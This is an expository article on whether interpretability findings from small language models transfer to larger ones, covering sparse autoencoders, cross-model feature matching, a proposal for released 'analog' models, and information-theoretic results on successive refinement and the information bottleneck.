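# When the features of small models carry over to large ones: successive refinement and the evidence

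## What it means for a large model to keep a small model's features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, using their internal states as well as their behaviour. Much of this research uses small language models, which need little computing power and whose weights anyone can download. The models of most concern for safety are far larger, and their developers often keep the weights private. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes academic groups as studying small open models and "hoping their findings generalize". That hope is reasonable if networks of different sizes learn the same things. Otherwise, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the field may be wasting substantial effort and should study the large models directly or build tools that automate the work.

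Suppose a researcher looks inside a small language model and finds a direction that responds to Arabic script. Should the researcher expect to find the same feature in a model a thousand times larger, and what would count as finding it?

### Representations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token in its context as a vector of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually treated as a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the requirement that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

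Single neurons are often poor candidates for features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores features along overlapping directions and so can hold more features than it has neurons.

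A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo this overlap. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a constant offset. Each d is the direction of one latent, the SAE's learned unit, and f(x) is how strongly that latent responds to the input. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary size. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the responses, so most f values are zero for any one input. A latent is active when its f value is above zero.

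A latent is a candidate for a feature, and it can fit the property imperfectly. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. Removing that latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the model uses it. But the latent was inactive on some Arabic tokens, such as several cases of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active.

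### Eight animals, sorted in different ways

A toy example shows how a more detailed description can keep or lose what a rough one contained. A small model can represent only one yes-or-no distinction, which it uses to sort eight animals into mammals and birds. A larger model can represent four groups. The last two columns show two ways it might use them.

| Animal | Class | Class and movement | Habitat |
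|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Mammal | Walking mammal | Grassland |
| Squirrel | Mammal | Walking mammal | Forest |
| Bat | Mammal | Flying or swimming mammal | Cave |
| Dolphin | Mammal | Flying or swimming mammal | Sea |
| Woodpecker | Bird | Flying bird | Forest |
| Swiftlet | Bird | Flying bird | Cave |
| Penguin | Bird | Flightless bird | Sea |
| Ostrich | Bird | Flightless bird | Grassland |

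Sorting by class and movement refines the rough sorting, since anyone who knows that an animal is a flightless bird also knows that it is a bird. Sorting by habitat cuts across the rough sorting, because every habitat contains one mammal and one bird. Someone who knows only that the animal lives in the sea has to guess whether it is the dolphin or the penguin. Sorting by habitat produces more groups than sorting by class, but it gives no information about class.

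The difference can be measured in bits. The class label takes one bit and each four-group label takes two. Adding one bit to the class label gives the class-and-movement label, but a description that gives both class and habitat needs three bits, which is enough to name every animal individually. In information theory, the exact version of this distinction for descriptions that tolerate some error is called successive refinement.

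A large neural network can "keep" a small one's features in at least three senses. Compatibility of information means that some function, however complicated, can compute the small model's activations from the large model's for every input in question. Compatibility of units means that each of the small model's features has a counterpart in the large model or splits cleanly into several narrower ones. Compatibility of function means that tools and explanations developed on the small model still work on the large one. Examples of tools are probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour). An explanation might be a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a task.

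A larger model can keep the information in a smaller model's unit without keeping the unit itself. Suppose the larger model has learned the class-and-movement groups and stores them in two on-off units. Unit P is on for the bat, dolphin, woodpecker and swiftlet. Unit Q is on for the bat, dolphin, penguin and ostrich. Each of the four groups then has its own pattern, and the class is fully recoverable, because an animal is a bird whenever exactly one unit is on, and a mammal otherwise. Even so, each unit is on for two mammals and two birds, so neither correlates with class, and a researcher who searches for a "bird" unit by correlation will find nothing. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold, can classify at most six of the eight animals correctly.

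*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder case with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, three for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because the training penalty is lower when one "blue square" latent is active than when "blue" and "square" are both active. Both dictionaries carry the same information, and a probe for blue still works if it adds up the three blue latents. But the latents no longer form a tree, because "blue square" descends from both "blue" and "square".

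Real language models also agree more in some respects than in others. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much that preference changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the preferences and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Some of the agreement on preferences came from models reaching the same answers. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed on questions that both models got right.

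In the open models, whose internal representations could be measured, the size of the change that a deletion made in the final representation agreed well between models (median 0.84), but the change's alignment with the direction separating the two answers agreed poorly (0.20). The smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, was an outlier even compared with larger models in its own family, though it also had low confidence in its answers in general. These results don't measure whether features match, but they are a reason to test each kind of compatibility separately.

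Even "the same mechanism" is ambiguous. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models might correspond: in what they do, when they develop in training, where they sit, how they interact with other parts, and what geometric structure they occupy. He then looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that attend to the immediately preceding token. He studied nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps at every size, but their positions varied considerably, especially between sizes. In these models, one could therefore predict when a larger model will develop such a head much more reliably than where it will be.

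### Larger dictionaries and larger models

Researchers use "small" and "large" for two different comparisons. In the first, they keep the model fixed and vary the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of a single model, and Leask and colleagues used 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Every dictionary in these experiments approximates the same activations (the vector x in the SAE equation), so a researcher can compare the directions of the latents directly. If a latent disappears or divides as the dictionary grows (dividing is called feature splitting), only the description of the model has changed.

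The other comparison varies the model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents for each. Activation vectors have 2,304 numbers in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one, so directions in the two models can't be compared directly. So the researchers ran the same text through both models and paired latents that responded to the same tokens.

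A progression from coarse to fine latents in one model shows how SAEs describe a fixed set of activations, but it does not show that a larger model would have learned finer versions of the same features. Bricken and colleagues point out that a low correlation between latents from two models may arise because the models learned different features, or because the two dictionaries split the same features into latents differently. Correlations between latents cannot by themselves show which explanation is correct.

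### The proposal for analog models

Some policy proposals depend on transfer between model sizes. In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, four researchers at the company Martian argue that governments should require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" of it (Upadhyay, Bandi et al., 2025).

An analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters. The laboratory would train it on the same data with the same objectives, distil it from the large model (that is, train it to imitate the large model's outputs), and publish its weights one to three months after deploying the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on a model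 closely related to one they cannot inspect, and the laboratory would not have to disclose the large model.

The case that a large model keeps a small model's features rests on more than a general similarity between networks. Shared data and distillation remove some of the reasons the two models might differ. The position paper also describes two studies, one led by its co-author Narmeen Oozeer, in which researchers moved steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones with little loss of effect. Its proponents acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale, where a smaller analog could not reveal them, and they call for continued testing.

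Under the 5% cap, the frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many parameters as its analog, but in the steering experiments the paper describes, the larger model has at most eight times as many as the smaller one. The paper does report that the geometry of token embeddings, the vectors with which a model starts its computation, stays similar over a wider range, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. However, similar embeddings do not establish that features computed in later layers match.

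According to Upadhyay and colleagues, researchers using sparse dictionary learning found thousands of features shared between language models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters, "establishing a near one-to-one mapping between scales". They cite *Towards Monosemanticity*, which contains no such comparison. In that paper, Bricken and colleagues analysed a 512-neuron part of a one-layer transformer. To measure shared features, they trained a second transformer of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed. For each of 4,096 latents from the first model, they looked for the latent in the second model whose activity correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same with neurons.

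That is good evidence that SAEs find something reproducible. But several latents in one model can share the same best match in the other, so the mapping is not one-to-one, and the two models are the same size. Bricken and colleagues call the result "the most minimal version of universality". They suspect that many of their features are universal in a deeper sense, but they base this on resemblances to features reported in other models, such as detectors for German text, rather than on systematic matching.

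Other work does not obviously supply the missing result. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which may be where the figure of 70 million comes from. Its main experiments interpret and edit latents within one model at a time. Lan and colleagues did match latents between models of different sizes, but they did not expect every latent to have a partner. Several latents often shared the same partner, and they removed those cases to obtain the one-to-one pairs in their main results.

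The citation therefore doesn't support the feature-mapping claim, and the case for analog models has to rest mainly on the steering experiments, which test function. Barez and colleagues, who include Upadhyay and Oozeer from this line of work, are more cautious in their 2026 survey. They find support for the idea that different models develop similar algorithms. They call the stronger idea, that the models' internal representations converge on a shared form, "less supported", and note that recent studies find the evidence for it fragile.

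## Describing a number with one, two and three bits

In the animal example, a description either identified an animal's group or it did not. But activations are vectors of real numbers, which a finite number of bits can only approximate. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, a part of information theory, covers such approximate descriptions.

A sender observes a random quantity X, the source, and transmits some bits about it. A receiver turns the bits into a reconstruction X̂. The rate is the number of bits per sample of the source. The distortion is the average of some measure of error d(X, X̂), such as the squared difference. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that allows a distortion of at most D:

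R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂) over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average d(X, X̂) ≤ D

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the average number of bits by which knowing X̂ reduces uncertainty about X. The formula gives the limit for a sender who encodes long blocks of independent samples together.

Suppose the sender has transmitted a rough description with distortion D₁, at the minimum rate R(D₁), and the receiver then asks for a smaller distortion D₂. Successive refinement is possible if R(D₂) − R(D₁) more bits are enough to reach D₂. The combined description is then as good as any the sender could have designed from scratch with the same total number of bits.

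### One number at a time

*Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) begins with a case in which successive refinement fails. The source is a single number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the distortion is squared error. With k bits, the sender can divide the number line into 2ᵏ cells and say which cell contains the number.

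Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, derived two conditions that the best division must meet. Each reconstruction must be the average of the numbers in its cell, and each boundary must lie midway between the reconstructions on either side of it. Beyond two cells the solution requires numerical methods. A reference sheet from Linköping University, *Tables and Formulas for Image Coding and Data Compression* (2023), lists these values:

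| Bits | Cell boundaries | Reconstructions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±0.7979 | 0.3634 |
| 2 | 0, ±0.9816 | ±0.4528, ±1.5104 | 0.1175 |
| 3 | 0, ±0.5005, ±1.0500, ±1.7479 | ±0.2451, ±0.7560, ±1.3439, ±2.1519 | 0.0345 |

The best one-bit description gives the number's sign. The best two-bit description keeps the boundary at 0 and adds two more, so each of its cells lies inside a one-bit cell. A sender who has transmitted the sign can therefore send one more bit to complete the best two-bit description.

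The best two-bit description has boundaries at ±0.9816, but the nearest boundaries in the best three-bit description are at ±1.0500. The number 1.02, for example, belongs to the outermost two-bit cell, but its three-bit cell runs from 0.5005 to 1.0500 and mostly contains numbers from the neighbouring two-bit cell. A receiver who knows only the three-bit cell would therefore guess the wrong two-bit cell. This happens for about 3% of numbers.

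The boundary moves because Max's conditions place it midway between the reconstructions on either side. In the two-bit description these are 0.4528 and 1.5104, so the boundary is at 0.9816. In the three-bit description they are 0.7560 and 1.3439, so it is at 1.0500. Adding reconstructions shifts the old boundaries as well as creating new ones, so the sender has to know in advance that three bits will be available.

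Requiring the three-bit cells to nest inside the two-bit cells raises the squared error by less than 1% over the best three-bit description. If the sender keeps the two-bit cells and splits each of them as well as possible, the new boundaries fall at about ±0.47 and ±1.69, and the squared error is about 0.0348.

### Long blocks of numbers

The failure disappears if the sender collects n independent normal numbers and describes them together. The cells are now regions of n-dimensional space, and they don't have to be boxes built from separate intervals. For a Gaussian (normal) source with variance σ², the rate-distortion function under squared error is

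R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

With a variance of 1, rates of one, two and three bits per number allow squared errors of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. These are all lower than the errors in the table because block coding is more efficient, even when no refinement is needed.

Equitz and Cover show that the optimal descriptions also fit together. Their construction builds the source from the rough description upwards, by adding independent Gaussian variables:

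- X̂₁, the rough description, has variance σ² − D₁.
- X̂₂, the detailed description, equals X̂₁ + U, where U has variance D₁ − D₂.
- X, the source, equals X̂₂ + W, where W has variance D₂.

If σ² = 1, D₁ = 1/4 and D₂ = 1/16, the three variances are 12/16, 3/16 and 1/16, which add up to σ². The optimal reconstruction at distortion D has variance σ² − D and differs from the source by independent noise of variance D. X̂₁ and X̂₂ both have these properties, so each is optimal at its own distortion.

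To turn this into a code, the sender and receiver agree on a random list of 2ⁿᴿ⁽ᴰ¹⁾ rough vectors and a second list of increments. The sender finds the rough vector closest to the data, then the increment that brings their sum closest to the data. With blocks of 20 numbers and one bit per number at each stage, each list has about a million entries, so the sender makes about two million comparisons. A one-step code at the same total rate would have about a trillion entries. The distortions approach D₁ and D₂ as the blocks get longer.

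The rates add up because the error left by the rough description behaves like a new Gaussian source with variance D₁. Reducing it to D₂ takes ½ log₂(D₁/D₂) bits, and

½ log₂(σ²/D₁) + ½ log₂(D₁/D₂) = ½ log₂(σ²/D₂)

*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) uses this result to justify compressing a language model's weights in stages. It treats the weights as Gaussian numbers and requires only that the reconstructed weights be accurate. The argument does not involve the model's features.

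### The Markov condition

Equitz and Cover's main theorem gives the exact condition for any source and any measure of error. Refinement from D₁ to D₂ is possible if and only if there are two reconstructions, X̂₁ and X̂₂, with three properties:

- Their distortions are at most D₁ and D₂.
- Each is optimal, so that I(X; X̂₁) = R(D₁) and I(X; X̂₂) = R(D₂).
- They form a Markov chain X → X̂₂ → X̂₁.

The Markov chain means that X̂₁ depends on X only through X̂₂. Someone with the detailed description could produce the rough one, perhaps using random noise, without looking at the source again. In the Gaussian construction, they would shrink X̂₂ slightly and add noise.

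Kostina and Tuncel (2017), in *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources*, explain the condition in terms of the receiver's remaining uncertainty. After the first stage, the sender is in effect compressing a new source, X given the rough description. After the second stage, the receiver must be as uncertain about X as if the sender had used the best one-step description. If the rough description contains something about X that the detailed one lacks, the receiver learns more than the best one-step description would reveal, and the sender has used extra bits to convey it.

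The proof is short if one starts from a theorem by Rimoldi about codes with two stages. It applies whether or not the code wastes bits. A sender can achieve distortions D₁ and D₂ with R₁ bits at the first stage and R₂ bits in total if and only if there are reconstructions that meet the distortion limits and satisfy

I(X; X̂₁) ≤ R₁ and I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) ≤ R₂

Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues, in *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, derive the Markov condition from this in a few lines. Suppose first that refinement is possible, so that R₁ = R(D₁) and R₂ = R(D₂). Then

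R(D₂) ≥ I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) = I(X; X̂₂) + I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂) ≥ I(X; X̂₂) ≥ R(D₂)

The equality splits the total information into what X̂₂ provides and what X̂₁ adds once X̂₂ is known. The last inequality holds because no reconstruction with distortion D₂ can provide less information about X than R(D₂). Since the line begins and ends with the same quantity, every inequality in it must hold with equality. X̂₂ is therefore optimal, and I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂) = 0, which is the Markov condition. The same reasoning at the first stage shows that X̂₁ is optimal.

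For the other direction, suppose the two optimal reconstructions form a Markov chain. Then X̂₁ gives no information about X beyond what X̂₂ gives, so I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) = I(X; X̂₂) = R(D₂). Rimoldi's conditions hold with R₁ = R(D₁) and R₂ = R(D₂), so a code with no wasted bits exists. Its reconstructions form a tree, with the rough ones near the root and a separate set of detailed ones branching from each.

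V. Koshelev defined the same problem in the late 1970s, under the name "divisibility", and showed that the Markov condition is sufficient. Equitz and Cover later proved that the condition is also necessary and found a source that violates it. *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) also credits Koshelev with the proof of sufficiency and Equitz and Cover with the proof of necessity.

### A detailed description that drops a symbol

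In the counterexample, X can be 1, 2 or 3. The middle value has probability p, and the outer two share the rest equally. The error is |X − X̂|, so confusing 1 with 3 produces twice the error of confusing 1 with 2. The example works only if p is below 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17.

The table below shows the optimal descriptions at two levels of distortion when p is 0.1. Each row gives the probabilities of the three source values after the receiver sees a particular symbol.

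| Description | Symbol received | How often | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough (D₁ = 0.844) | 1 | 25% | 55.6% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Rough | 2 | 50% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Rough | 3 | 25% | 35.6% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| Detailed (D₂ = 0.46) | 1 | 50% | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Detailed | 3 | 50% | 18% | 10% | 72% |

The rough description uses all three symbols, but the detailed one never uses the symbol 2. When bits are scarce, 2 is a safe guess because it is never off by more than one. With more bits, the sender can usually indicate which end of the range X is at, so it no longer makes sense to keep the symbol 2 as a safe guess. X also equals 2 too rarely to justify keeping the symbol for that value alone.

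As a result, the probability that X is the middle value is 10% whichever symbol arrives, so the detailed description contains no information about whether it is. The rough description contains a little, since the probability is 11.1% after a 2 and 8.9% otherwise. Processing the detailed description cannot recover information it lacks, so X → X̂₂ → X̂₁ cannot be a Markov chain, and refinement fails.

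In the terms of the previous section, this is a failure of information and not just a change of units, but it is a very small one. The rough description in this example uses about 0.017 bits per symbol and the detailed one about 0.25, so a sender who transmitted both would waste at most 0.017 bits per symbol.

The middle symbol returns once the permitted distortion falls below about 0.13, because the sender then has to identify some of the 2s correctly. For pairs of distortions at which both optimal descriptions use all three symbols, Equitz and Cover give an exact test, which holds for any p. Refinement is possible if and only if

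(1 + e^R′(D₁)) (1 + e^R′(D₂)) ≤ 2

Here R′ is the slope of the rate-distortion function, with the rate in natural-logarithm units. The slope is negative, and it is steeper at lower distortions, where reducing the error further takes more bits. For the rough description in the table, e^R′(D₁) is 0.8, so e^R′(D₂) can be at most 1/9, which corresponds to a distortion of about 0.11.

The rough description therefore has no perfect refinement at any distortion between 0.11 and 0.84, but it has one at every distortion below 0.11. A sufficiently detailed description is close to a copy of the source, and anyone with a copy can compute every rougher description.

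### Which sources allow refinement

Equitz and Cover prove that refinement is always possible in three cases:

- a Gaussian source with squared error;
- a Laplacian source with absolute error (the Laplacian distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian);
- any source with finitely many values and Hamming distortion, which counts every wrong reconstruction as an error of 1.

In the Laplacian case, the detailed reconstruction equals the rough one with probability (D₂/D₁)² and otherwise differs from it by a Laplacian-distributed amount. If the sender halves the distortion, a quarter of the reconstructions stay the same.

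The source in the three-valued counterexample is refinable under Hamming distortion. The optimal description leaves out the rarest values at first and adds them as the permitted error falls, and each value keeps its symbol once it has one. No value is a safe guess under this measure, because confusing 1 with 2 is as bad as confusing 1 with 3. Refinability therefore depends on both the source and the measure of error. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) notes that every source with finitely many values is refinable under another measure, logarithmic loss. This measure is closely related to compression for prediction, the subject of the next section.

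The result can fail when a source differs only slightly from a Gaussian. Chow and Berger (1997) identified one class of such sources in *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures*. These sources draw each number from one of several symmetrically arranged bell curves.

Even a Gaussian source can't always be refined without wasting bits if the receiver's requirements are more complicated. Nayak and colleagues consider pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers with a separate limit on the squared error of each. For some combinations of limits, the best rough description tracks a single weighted combination of the two numbers. If the limits then tighten so that a different combination is needed, the bits in the old description are partly wasted. The waste can reach 0.161 bits when all the limits matter, and 0.5 bits when the first stage limits the error in only one number and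 the second stage limits the error in the other.

### How many bits nesting can waste

When perfect refinement is impossible, a sender can still make the detailed description extend the rough one by using extra bits. The rate loss at stage i is Rᵢ − R(Dᵢ), where Rᵢ is the total bits per sample sent by the end of that stage. For the eight animals, sending class before habitat would cause a rate loss of one bit at the second stage, because knowing the class does not help specify the habitat.

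In *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, Lastras and Berger (2001) prove that under squared error, for any source of independent samples and any two distortions, some nested code has a rate loss of at most half a bit per sample at each stage. A similar bound holds for more than two stages. If the first stage must be perfectly efficient, the loss at the second is at most one bit per sample. In *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes*, Feng and Effros (2003) reduced the half-bit bound to 0.3802 bits and the one-bit bound to 0.7250.

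The half-bit bound comes from replacing the optimal descriptions with noisy copies of the source. Let N be Gaussian noise with variance D. The noisy copy X + N has a squared error of D, and its information about X exceeds R(D) by at most half a bit. To see why, let X̂ be an optimal reconstruction at distortion D, with N independent of both X and X̂. Then

I(X; X + N) ≤ I(X; X̂) + I(X; X + N | X̂) ≤ R(D) + ½

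Someone who already has X̂ can learn only about the remaining error, X − X̂, from the noisy copy. That error has a mean square of at most D, so it is no stronger than the Gaussian noise added to it, and the noisy copy can convey at most ½ log₂(1 + 1) = ½ bit about the error.

Noisy copies also nest automatically. Adding more noise to a slightly noisy copy gives a very noisy copy without using the source, so the Markov condition holds for every source. This method comes close to full efficiency by using noisy copies in place of the optimal descriptions. Lastras and Berger's theorem guarantees that a good nested pair exists, but not that the best rough and best detailed descriptions resemble each other.

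A nested three-bit description of a single Gaussian number comes within 1% of the lowest possible error, but the best three-bit description has different boundaries. If a sender or a training procedure minimises only error, the description that does not nest is slightly better, and there is no benefit to preserving the two-bit cells.

Half a bit per sample can also be a large fraction of a rough description's length, or even exceed it. *Incremental Refinement using a Gaussian Test Channel* (Østergaard and Zamir, 2011) studies a "bursty" source, whose values are usually modest and very occasionally enormous. At low rates, a noisy copy of such a source can need arbitrarily many times more bits than the optimal description, though never more than half a bit extra per sample. If a rough description uses 0.1 bits per sample, a scheme could discard it entirely and start again while staying within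 the half-bit bound.

Even where perfect refinement is possible, not every pair of optimal codes achieves it. In *Stealing Bits from a Quantized Source*, Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2002) studied further compression of the output of a Gaussian code that wasn't designed for refinement. For a source with variance 1, the output of any optimal code at two bits per sample can be compressed to one bit per sample with a squared error of about 0.297, compared with the one-bit optimum of 0.25. The gap is equivalent to about 0.12 bits per sample, so the coarsened code is nearly efficient.

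Cohen and colleagues also proved that for some optimal codes no better coarsening exists. A tree-structured code would reach 0.25, but other codes that are just as good at two bits contain no optimal one-bit description. The Gaussian theorem therefore guarantees only that someone who wants nested codes can build them. Two people who separately design optimal codes, one at each rate, may produce codes that don't nest. The coarsened code's near-efficiency is not evidence that it matches the one-bit code somebody else built.

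A perfectly nested sequence can also omit a particular property from its early stages. In *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, Gong and Gong (2026) construct a source from two independent Gaussian numbers, A with a large variance and B with a small one, and a one-bit "caption" that gives the sign of B. If the variances are 16 and 1, the first two bits reduce squared error most when both describe A. The code is optimal at every stage and each stage extends the one before, but its first two bits contain no information about the caption.

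Gong and Gong found a milder version of this in real images. They compared codes whose early bits helped reconstruct pixels with codes whose early bits helped determine captions. After a quarter of the code, the pixel-ordered version held 0.68 nats of information per word-like unit of the caption (a nat is about 1.44 bits), against 1.97 for the caption-ordered version. Both kinds of code refine an image step by step, but which properties appear early depends on the measure of error, and a property that matters to a human reader may contribute very little to squared error.

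## Keeping only the information that predicts a target

Squared error counts every part of the source, including parts the receiver will never use. A language model's training objective is narrower, since it depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. The ability to reproduce the text so far lowers the loss only if it helps with that prediction. An account of what such a model keeps should therefore be based on prediction instead of reconstruction.

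Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, make a similar objection to rate-distortion theory. Someone has to choose a measure of error before applying the theory, and that choice, which they call "an arbitrary feature selection", determines which features of the source matter. In their example of speech, a transcript needs far fewer bits than a recording and keeps every word, but it is useless for reproducing the sound wave.

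The features that explain most of the variation in an image can be less useful for classifying it than those that explain little. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained classifiers on small photographs projected onto either the directions in which pixel values vary most or those in which they vary least. Test accuracy was 45% with the highest-variance directions, which accounted for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which accounted for only 20%. Reconstruction and classification were much better aligned for images without backgrounds.

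*Goal-Oriented Ordered Autoencoding for Successive Refinement in Progressive Communication* (Liao and Bega, 2026) reports a wider gap. Liao and Bega compressed photographs with a network trained to minimise reconstruction error. The reconstructions looked plausible, but a classifier that was 77.5% accurate on the originals was only 18.9% accurate on them. Some of that drop may have occurred because the classifier was not retrained on reconstructed images. Balestriero and LeCun avoided this problem by training a new classifier for each projection.

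### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues' alternative is to name a target Y, such as the words spoken or the next token, and to judge a description of X by what it reveals about Y. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the best such description T within a budget of λ bits:

maximise I(Y; T) over all ways of producing T from X with I(X; T) ≤ λ

T may use randomness, but it can depend on Y only through X. A solution is an optimal code for the budget λ, and a larger budget gives a more detailed code. If X is one of the eight animals and Y is its habitat, the optimal two-bit code gives the habitat and leaves out everything else about the animal.

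Tishby and colleagues show that an optimal code has to satisfy

q(t|x) = q(t) exp(−β D(x, t)) / Z(x)

Here q(t|x) is the probability of sending the symbol t for the input x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β grows with the budget. D(x, t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the prediction of Y from t matches the prediction from x. It plays the role of squared error, but it follows from the relationship between X and Y, so nobody has to choose it. Two inputs that lead to the same predictions receive the same code, even if they look very different.

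Ordinary training addresses half of this problem. Classifiers and language models minimise cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) point out in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that minimising cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Y; T), where T is a hidden layer. Cross-entropy does not explicitly reward a small I(X; T), so whether trained networks come close to optimal codes is a separate question.

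### Refinement with a fixed target

Let T₁ be an optimal code for a small budget λ₁ and T₂ an optimal code for a larger budget λ₂, with the same source and the same target. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, say that refinement holds if some pair of optimal codes satisfies

T₂ = (T₁, S₂)

The detailed code is then the rough code plus a supplement S₂. Both its cost and its usefulness split into two parts:

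I(X; T₂) = I(X; T₁) + I(X; S₂ | T₁)

I(Y; T₂) = I(Y; T₁) + I(Y; S₂ | T₁)

The supplement uses λ₂ − λ₁ bits. Refinement holds if those bits can raise the information about Y to that of the best code designed from scratch with λ₂ bits. As with squared error, this is equivalent to the Markov condition X → T₂ → T₁.

Engineers can train a code to nest, so that its first part works as a shorter code. Liao and Bega turned each image into a sequence of 36 nine-bit symbols and trained the system to classify the image from many different initial portions of the sequence. It was 72.9% accurate with the first 25 symbols and 74.4% accurate with all 36. The code nests because the training rewarded accurate classification from these initial portions. Separately trained models have no such reward in their objectives, so any nesting between them has to come from the optimal codes themselves.

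In some cases, such as when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, an optimal nested pair always exists. When both are single numbers, an optimal code is X plus independent Gaussian noise, and such noisy copies nest, as in Lastras and Berger's proof. *Scalable Vector Gaussian Information Bottleneck* (Mahvari, Kobayashi and Zaidi, 2021) uses the same construction for Gaussian vectors, with less noise at each stage.

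In another case, Y is a function of X, as when every photograph has exactly one correct label. One optimal code sends the label with probability α and a blank otherwise. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the information, and someone with the 0.8 code can obtain the 0.4 code by blanking half of its remaining labels. This proves that refinement is possible, but Charvin and colleagues call the solution "not very interesting", since it is only a noisy copy of the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that such trivial codes are optimal at every budget up to the full information in the label. They conclude that a representation can be optimal in this sense without being a useful summary of the input.

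When Y is a function of X, there are many other optimal codes, and they need not nest. Any code computed from Y alone is optimal for its budget, because every bit it holds about X is also a bit about Y. Suppose the target is the animal's name. Then the one-bit class label is optimal, and so are both two-bit labels, class-and-movement and habitat. Only class-and-movement refines the class label, but optimising a two-bit code could produce either. The theorem guarantees only that some optimal pair nests, as Equitz and Cover's theorem does for Gaussian sources.

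### A geometric test

For cases without a formula, Charvin and colleagues restate the Markov condition geometrically. Each symbol of a code gives the receiver a probability for every value of X. If X has three values, these probabilities are a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about X. A code is a set of such points, and their average, weighted by how often each symbol occurs, is the original distribution of X.

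The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. For two points it is a segment, and for three points not on a line it is a triangle. The test is whether every point of the rough code lies inside the convex hull of the detailed code's points.

The table below gives one rough code and two possible detailed codes for a source with probabilities 40%, 20% and 40%. The numbers illustrate the geometry and are not solutions to a particular bottleneck problem.

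| Code | Symbol | How often | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | a | 50% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Rough | b | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Detailed, two symbols | c | 50% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Detailed, two symbols | d | 50% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Detailed, three symbols | e | 37.5% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Detailed, three symbols | f | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Detailed, three symbols | g | 37.5% | 5% | 10% | 85% |

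The two-symbol code fails because no mixture of c and d gives a, even though c and d hold far more information about X. The only point on the segment from c to d with a 50% chance of X = 1 has a 25% chance of X = 2, but a has a 20% chance.

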